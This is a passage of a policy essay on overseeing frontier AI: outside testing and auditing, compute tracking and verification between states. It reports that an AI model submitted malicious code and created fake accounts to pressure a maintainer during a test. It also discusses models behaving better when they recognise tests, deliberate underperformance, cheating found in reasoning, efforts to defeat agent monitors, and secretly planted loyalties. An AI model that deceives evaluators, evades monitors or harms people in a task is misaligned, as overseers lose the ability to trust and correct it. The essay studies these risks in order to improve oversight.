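A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which independently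 evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company has good reason to punish careless handling of secrets, but one that wanted to silence critics could give the same reason. The case does show a gap in SB 53, which leaves outside evaluators off its list of protected recipients. A researcher who took a concern to METR might have no protection under that part of the law, even though companies must describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list without protecting leaks to competitors or the press.

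In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, the effect on government could go beyond losing three informants, because employees who keep quiet also stop correcting the documents the company sends to officials.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues looked at what governments have done in places without a frontier developer. The study covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya, and leaves out the United States and China. They searched for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents.

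Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas and 11 had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were guidance, strategies or proposals that a developer could ignore without breaking the law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models.

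Incident reports in these places often go through channels that governments built for other purposes. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. For example, a bank that uses a chatbot may have to report a failure to its financial regulator, while the company that trained the model reports nothing. This can work for a faulty loan system, but it works badly for a hidden flaw in the model itself, because several regulators might each see one small failure and miss the common cause.

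Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national security, where many of the rules are unpublished. This was reasonable for a study of public documents, but it leaves out the area where an AI workforce loyal to one leader would be most dangerous. They also counted concentration in the AI market only where it could seriously damage a sector of the economy. A set of rules could therefore be complete by their measure and still miss most of what Forethought fears.

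### What governments can't see after release

Signatories of the EU code have to keep assessing their models after release. They also have to follow media reports, research and incident databases, and let users and other companies report problems. In the three states, the public can report incidents directly to the authorities, who may review those reports but don't have to.

None of the state laws requires companies to hand over usage data. A developer might know that millions of people asked its chatbot how to vote, or that one customer used it to profile journalists, without having to tell anyone. If it bans a customer for running a propaganda campaign, it can decide whether to publish the case. Public databases supply some of the missing information. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Part of the increase may come from people paying more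 attention, and such databases can only include incidents that somebody noticed.

Incident reports can miss harm that an AI agent causes through many small decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Over a month it lost money through many poor decisions, such as selling metal cubes below cost and giving large discounts to employees who asked for them. No single sale would have justified an incident report. An agent that selects tax audits could show a bias against opposition donors in the same gradual way, and someone would have to examine thousands of its decisions to find it.

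Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks are poorly suited to systems that act continuously. They also doubt that disclosure by developers is enough when responsibility is spread across several organisations. In the tax example, the developer knows how it trained the model, a contractor knows what instructions the agent received, and the tax office knows whom it audited. The bias might become visible only if someone combined this information, and a tax office that wanted the bias would not help them do so.

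Even the developer cannot see some uses of its models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private hardware without the developer receiving any logs. A ministry can likewise run a model on its own secure computers, so the most sensitive government uses may leave the fewest traces outside government.

Requiring companies to give governments full records of conversations would create its own political risk, because officials could read what their critics had asked. Companies could instead report summary information, such as the share of conversations about elections, the number of accounts closed for political manipulation, and which public agencies had bought their models and for what purpose. These summaries would expose few individuals and help regulators decide what to investigate, but regulators would still be relying on the companies' own counts.

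## Testing and auditing AI models

Governments that don't want to rely on a company's own figures can have outsiders test its models or audit the company. An auditor may read records and interview staff without using a model. Tests and audits can give different results, because a model might pass every test even if its developer ignores half of its own safety framework, or fail despite its developer's care.

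METR, the nonprofit evaluator involved in the OpenAI dispute, does some testing and some auditing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has since begun reviewing companies' reports on their own risks, which is closer to auditing, but it has no legal standard to hold the companies to.

### From access agreement to publication

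An outside test starts with an agreement on what the testers may see, what they must keep secret, who can remove material from their report and who pays. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an agreement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

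The testers then turn a worry into tasks they can score. To test whether a model would help a president defy the courts, they might write 300 unlawful orders, add some lawful ones to catch a model that refuses everything, and decide what counts as help before seeing the answers. Otherwise, they could choose a definition that lets the model pass.

A model that refuses every unlawful order in a test may still obey some in use. A model that obeys one unlawful order in a hundred has about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 test orders (0.99 to the power of 300). If a ministry gave that model 10,000 such orders, it would obey about 100. This calculation assumes that the test orders resemble the ones a real president would give.

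The company can respond by fixing the model, disputing the findings or asking for redactions. Reviews of written risk reports follow a similar course. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a different Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of a staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

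Testers need the right to publish before they start. Otherwise a company could commission ten tests and release the most flattering one.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What testers can establish | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | How the public version answers ordinary users and simple tricks | Hidden aims, and abilities that refusals conceal |
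| Model without safeguards | What a thief or an insider could do with the model | Whether the model is holding back |
| Internal workings | Signs of hidden aims or of deliberate underperformance | Who gave the model an aim, and whether other models exist |
| Training records and staff | How the company built the model, who approved changes and what it hasn't released | Whatever the company keeps out of the records |

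Testers need a model without safeguards because a refusal is little evidence of what the model can do. If a public chatbot refuses to plan a cyberattack, the version that the company's engineers use may still be able to plan one well. The engineers' version matters more for political risk because the company's leaders can presumably get access to it.

The earlier experiments on hidden aims showed why testers want access to a model's internals and training data, but its written reasoning can help too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its results weren't misleading. Those answers were still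 the company's word, so a checklist protects better against honest mistakes than against deliberate concealment.

Giving testers deeper access also gives thieves another target. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testers who work on a company's premises and laptops avoid some of this danger, but the company can then see which files they open.

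### Illinois's annual audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance with SB 315 every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have no such requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the law applies wherever people in the state can use a model, and so covers practically every major developer in the world. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audit requirement with the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires outside audits of online platforms.

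MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, said the auditors would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company would publish a summary and give regulators a redacted version of the audit.

Auditors therefore mainly judge a company against a standard that it wrote itself. If the company has committed only to "consider appropriate safeguards", an auditor can confirm only that managers considered them. An audit is much more useful when the framework is specific. If a company has promised to test every model before its own staff use it, an auditor can compare the date of the tests with the date staff began using the model.

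The developer retains the auditor, and presumably also chooses and pays it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms and barred the firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Accountants also follow detailed common standards, so an inspector can tell whether they did the job properly. The standards for AI auditors are far less detailed, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about the same framework.

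The AI market may make the conflict of interest worse. Few developers are large enough to need an audit, so losing one as a client could ruin a specialist firm. A large consulting firm could survive the loss, and Anthropic already uses one, Accenture, as an evaluator. But a consulting firm that also earned fees from installing a developer's models would have another reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Illinois could avoid much of this conflict by assigning the auditors itself and charging developers for the cost.

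Personal ties are harder to remove than financial ones. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they faced the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, so it avoids the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by a client, but this doesn't make it easier for staff to criticise a friend's work.

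### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI itself. Although METR was not studying political risk, the answers bear on how quickly one company could gain an exclusive lead, and on how soon AI might do enough of the research for humans to miss a secret loyalty.

METR had much better access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included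 training measurements, the computing power used for each kind of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

Anthropic could still decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment was very well informed about the company but relied on Anthropic's records of how the models performed.

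METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The team was not unanimous, and the estimates vary widely:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
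| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index combines scores from many tests into one number. Its 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so other reasonable assumptions give a wider range. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The benchmark figures alone are therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that its speed doubled.

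METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors more important in late 2025. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

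In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of two for overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that algorithms would need to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, because computing power was not growing faster. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally to improving algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The polls are still poor evidence, because people judge their own productivity badly and these staff voted with emoji.

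Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Cotra, the redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so readers can't check the 80% figure. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

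Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, the public version left out nothing important to the report's conclusions. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies could go rogue, whereas the later assessment looked at how quickly a company was improving and why, which is information its rivals would want. An inquiry into whether one company had an exclusive lead would need the same commercial secrets, so its report would probably be heavily redacted too.

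The most useful result came from comparing the public and private versions of an Anthropic report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

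Anthropic's public statement left out a doubt that the company had written down, though the statement was not plainly false, since 1.97 is less than two. No outsider could have known about the omission from the public report alone. The doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly double the earlier rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

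Gyges had objected in September that METR had too few staff and only the authority Anthropic allowed it. In the assessment, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic weeks before the company sold shares to the public, which partly answers the charge that METR is too close to the company. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, since investors may have been pleased to hear that the models were improving faster. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can't order Anthropic to hand over a document or make one public.

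Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could then read the redacted evidence in private and check METR's reasoning without exposing the company's secrets to competitors.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so even a tester with full access may not learn how it behaves in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it detects 80% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 2%. If its successor detects 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the new model looks four times safer although it behaves no better in use.

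During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario with other Claude models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Counting only the runs in which a model voiced no suspicion would help a little to separate these explanations, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

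Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. The July test was realistic partly because the model had live internet access, which also let it reach a real project. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, after incidents such as the false tip in Philadelphia. This makes the tests safer, but probably also easier for the model to recognise. A coup would be especially hard to fake, because a model ordered to arrest the opposition could look for news of a crisis and find none.

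Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for activity that occurs when the model identifies a situation as a possible test, suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves worse. This method doesn't require the model's output to mention a test, but researchers do have to find the right activity. They can't use the method if a company only lets them converse with the model.

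Developers can also monitor models in use. METR has tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and developers can fix weaknesses found this way before an agent exploits them. Monitoring suits an agent that makes many small decisions, such as which tax returns to audit, because someone can stop it after the first few suspicious decisions. It would be much less effective against robot soldiers that obeyed the law for years and then carried out an illegal order in a single afternoon.

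### Checking for misuse by company leaders

A chief executive who misused a model would leave traces that ordinary safety tests don't look for, some of them in the logs of who uses the company's unrestricted internal models. An inspector could start with names, dates and the amount of use, and ask to read conversations only if something looked odd. For example, a security team might have good reason to spend weeks with such a model, but the same use by the chief executive's private office would need explaining. Inspectors should also look for gaps in the logs, because anyone senior enough to order the misuse could order the records deleted. The company should therefore keep a copy of the logs that no single executive can alter.

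The logs could also reveal exclusive access. METR's data included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. An inspector could compare that date with the day the first few people started using the model. A gap of a few weeks might only mean that the company was testing the model. If ten people had used a much stronger model for eight months while everyone else worked with its predecessor, the inspector would have found the kind of exclusive access that Forethought fears.

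Changes to a model's written rules are easier to check. An inspector could compare the published rules with those used in training, see who approved each change, and test how the model responds to the same unlawful orders before and after it. Deleting a rule against helping people seize power would be an obvious warning sign. However, a plotter could leave the rules alone and change the model's behavior by secretly adding a few thousand examples to the training data, so the inspector would need the training records too.

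Auditors could detect a secret project by checking how a company uses its computing power. Suppose a company has 500,000 AI chips and can explain what 97% of them are doing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the other 15,000 would provide about $263 million worth of computing a year, more than forty times the apparent cost of the final training run for DeepSeek's base model. Some of these chips may be idle or broken, so the discrepancy would justify questions but not an accusation. The check would also miss a loyalty added to an existing model, which might take too little computing to notice.

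METR's researchers at Anthropic could probably follow up some of these signs. But their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessors, so a project hidden from those employees would be hidden from METR too. Anyone inspecting a company's leaders needs access that those leaders can't restrict, and needs to report to someone other than the chief executive, such as independent directors or a legislative committee.

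Illinois's auditors will probably check little beyond what a company's safety framework mentions. Legislators could require each framework to state who may use unrestricted models, who can change the written rules and how the company accounts for its computing power. The auditors would then have specific promises to compare with the company's records each year.

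## Tracking computing power and checking agreements between states

To account for a company's computing power, an auditor has to know how many chips the company owns. Governments can find out much of this without relying on the company, because AI chips are physical goods that come from very few factories. Officials who know where the chips are can notice when somebody gathers enough of them to train a powerful model in secret. That would help against exclusive access and suspicion between states, but much less against voter manipulation, because a persuasive chatbot can run on modest hardware.

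### Why chips are easier to monitor than software

Unlike a chip, a finished AI model is just a large file that can be copied. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the leading open-weight models at about one terabyte, small enough for a thief to carry out of a building on a portable drive.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with nuclear technology. Each good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

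Large groups of chips are also hard to overlook. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on the small building that houses them. One open-source program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. That result comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

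Governments would have some data to start from. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has located the sites that house only about 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

### Following 20,000 chips from the factory to an inspection

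If a cloud company buys 20,000 AI chips, the manufacturer could report the sale to the government, with the serial numbers and delivery address. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to tracking such shipments. The record would go out of date if the buyer resold any of the chips, so each later owner would have to report as well.

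The company then registers its data centre, with the number of chips and the power supply. Officials can compare the register with the sales record, and both with the company's line of business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this last comparison because it is cheap and unintrusive. For example, officials would have reason to question a furniture retailer with 20,000 top AI chips. The paper also suggests auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies give each customer, since a customer can train a model without owning any chips.

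Under Belfield's plan, a developer would tell the government before a large training run what it plans to train and roughly how much computation it will use. This notice could later become a risk assessment and eventually a request for permission. To look for unreported runs, an auditor would send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor would not learn what the chip is computing.

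To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because even light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. Internet connections are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer. The method can show that a chip sold to a company in Ireland has not been moved to another continent, but not which building it is in. The chip also needs a secret key that its owner can't extract. Barnett and colleagues gave this kind of tracking their lowest readiness rating, which they reserve for technology without a working prototype.

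Finally, inspectors visit, count the chips and look for signs of tampering. If they find only 18,500 of the 20,000 chips, the other 1,500 may have broken, or the company may have sold them abroad. Barnett and colleagues consider periodic inspections ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes them as ready, but says they take a lot of labour and reveal nothing about the months between visits.

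A government that did all of this would know who could train a frontier model and roughly when, but auditors would still have to examine the model itself to check whether it was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. A central record of who is computing what also gives the government a new power, which a later section discusses.

### How much computation a model needs

Laws need a way to decide which training runs developers should report to officials. That decision should depend on the model's abilities, but nobody can measure those until the model exists. Belfield explains that governments therefore use the amount of computation as a substitute, because developers have to plan it in advance and more computation has usually produced more capable models.

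The standard estimate, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also uses, is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

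For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

*C* = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act would require the developer to evaluate the model's safety. It is less than a fifth of California's threshold of 10^26, so the model would not make its developer subject to SB 53.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^18, and the run takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B was of a similar size. It used 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 chips, which would take 67 days at the same speed per chip.

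Risky or prominent models can fall below these thresholds. If the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model stopped at 8 trillion tokens, training would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold, but the model would still not be harmless. Rahman also cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If that is right, one of the best-known models of 2025 was below California's threshold.

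### Where compute thresholds fail

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slow end of that range, a developer could match the model above a year later with 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. At the fast end, it would need only 3 × 10^23. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models every year. Lowering it to keep pace with efficiency would cover more and more developers.

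California counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold counts inference, the computation a model uses while it is working. A model that reasons for longer or tries a problem many times can perform better than its training would suggest. In the paper's example, an ability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer.

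*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring models by a weighted combination of the logarithms of training and inference computation. This would describe a model's abilities better than training computation alone, but it would be an awkward legal test. A developer knows how much computation it used for training, but the amount used for each answer depends on the customer and can change the day after release.

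Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. The formula applied to the small model doesn't count the computation used to train the large one. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, so a rule applied only to single data centres may miss it. Rahman thinks such runs cost more but are feasible, and that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together would make them detectable again.

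These failures matter more for some political risks than for others. A threshold would not have caught the small open-weight model that Hackenburg and colleagues made about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. It also would not reveal a loyalty that someone adds to an existing model with a little extra training. A threshold works better as a warning of exclusive access, because more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips. A company with ten times as much computing power as its rivals will probably stay ahead even as everyone's methods improve, and its data centres will still be visible.

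### Why monitoring may become harder

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Rahman and the researchers who wrote *Technical Requirements* also work there. Much of the detailed research on chip monitoring therefore comes from people who want monitoring for a stricter purpose than most governments do.

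Barnett argues that governments have a good chance of controlling a dangerous model only before it exists. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, so after training, governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere. Deleting the model would not solve this problem, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a suspicious rival that all of them are gone.

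Barnett then adds the gains in efficiency. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train this year. If efficiency improves threefold annually, in about two years it will take only 10,000, which is roughly where satellite images stop being reliable. If efficiency improves sixtyfold, the same drop will take about seven months. Governments would have to inspect ever smaller sites, which costs more and annoys more people, so political support would weaken just as the task became harder. He accepts that chip monitoring would fail altogether if one gaming card were enough to train such a model.

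The direction of this argument is convincing, but the timing is very uncertain. A minister can't tell from estimates that differ by a factor of 20 whether she has two years or seven months. Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Acting early is reasonable for cheap measures such as a chip register, which would be useful even if he is wrong about the danger. It isn't justified for every measure he lists, since some would restrict what researchers may study.

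One of his recommendations could make political risks worse. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies, because a few big data centres are easier to track than thousands of small ones. But those companies would decide who gets access to advanced AI. A university or newspaper investigating one of them might depend on it for computing power. If governments follow this advice, they should at least require cloud companies to serve customers on equal terms.

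### Checking another state

Verification between states cannot rely on courts and police, as domestic monitoring does, and it has to work even if the inspected government is lying. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that a state has not declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Data centres with 10,000 or more H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but a determined state might conceal one. Concealment on that scale matters because 10,000 chips could train a model above the EU's threshold in under two months, as in the example above. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. However, Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at technical feasibility and did not examine how the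 United States and China would check each other's inspections.

People often propose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. It keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Some of these methods suit AI chips, which inspectors can count and which have even fewer makers than nuclear equipment. Belfield proposes a similar international agency for AI, backed by a rule that only countries with certified regulation may import advanced chips.

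The comparison with nuclear monitoring has limits. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls every year, whereas physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Enriching uranium can leave traces for inspectors to sample, but they cannot tell by examining a chip whether it has trained a forbidden model or analysed medical scans. A thief could also make a thousand copies of a stolen model within a day, which is impossible with a stolen bomb.

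The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them, and the established nuclear powers accept its inspections only at sites they offer. An AI agreement, by contrast, would first have to bind the two strongest AI powers, the United States and China. Belfield's import rule would put little pressure on either, because American companies design the leading chips and China increasingly makes its own.

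Barnett therefore points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites. This is a better precedent because the two sides were rivals who deeply distrusted each other and had a great deal to hide. It shows that intrusive inspection is possible when leaders fear the alternative enough. But START inspectors could count missiles and warheads without learning how to build better ones, whereas an inspector who watches an AI training run closely might learn how to build a better AI system.

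The main tension in verification is between reliability and secrecy. The most reliable check would let a rival see every program that runs on every chip, but this would also expose company secrets, and perhaps military ones, to the competitor most eager to copy them. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence to keep it from other AI developers, and would presumably object even more strongly to showing it to Chinese officials.

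Researchers are looking for checks that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records evidence of all the data passing between a group of chips and the outside world. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other made. Inspectors could later use the record to test whether the owner had described its work honestly. The method covers only data centres that inspectors know about, so it can't detect hidden ones.

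Military data centres are the hardest to check, because a state may refuse all access to them and its rival can't tell whether the refusal protects ordinary secrets or a forbidden project. Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records would give some idea of how much computing power is inside. As a last resort, the two sides could switch off agreed groups of chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that they stay off. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the chips had been used for, but both sides would lose any useful work the chips could have done.

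Governments could use export controls to practise checking agreements between states. The United States already wants to know whether the chips it sells abroad are where the buyer promised, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that the same checks could later support a wider agreement. A government would learn whether location checks and video inspections work before relying on them for its security. The experience would only partly apply to rival powers, because they lack a buyer's incentive to cooperate in order to get more chips.

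### Racing between the United States and China

The strongest political objection to any limit on AI is that a country that slows its development may let a rival overtake it. President Trump seems to share this worry. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because if only one democracy restrained its developers, the most powerful systems might end up with a government that has fewer checks on its leaders.

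The best reply is that this is an argument against slowing down unilaterally, whereas verification lets each government make its restraint depend on evidence of the other's. Keeping a register of chips and data centres doesn't slow anyone down in the meantime, and a government without one would have nothing to show a rival if both later wanted an agreement. The two governments also share some fears, such as a company or a general using AI against them.

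Imperfect verification can still make cheating unattractive. Suppose inspectors, spies and whistleblowers together have a 15% chance each month of discovering a secret training project. A year-long project then has an 86% chance of being discovered (1 − 0.85^12). If training becomes three times as efficient and the project needs only four months, the chance falls to 48%. The monthly figure is invented, and the chances in successive months are not really independent, but the calculation shows how more efficient training helps cheats even if the monthly chance of discovery stays the same.

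The reply is weakest if leaders believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will dominate permanently. They might then decide that a 14% chance of getting away with breaking an agreement is worth taking, especially if they doubt that anyone would punish them.

China and the United States have agreed on much less than verification. At their September summit they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen at which they would share methods of testing models. The incident channel could stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But on 17 November,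 shortly before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

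The pledge would be extremely hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips from outside a command centre, but they can't tell whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation before approving it. The pledge also does little against an AI workforce loyal to one leader, because a president who personally ordered robot soldiers to close parliament would count as human involvement. Protection against this comes from having several people who can refuse such an order, and the published accounts of the pledge don't mention requiring that.

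### The Manchester Compact

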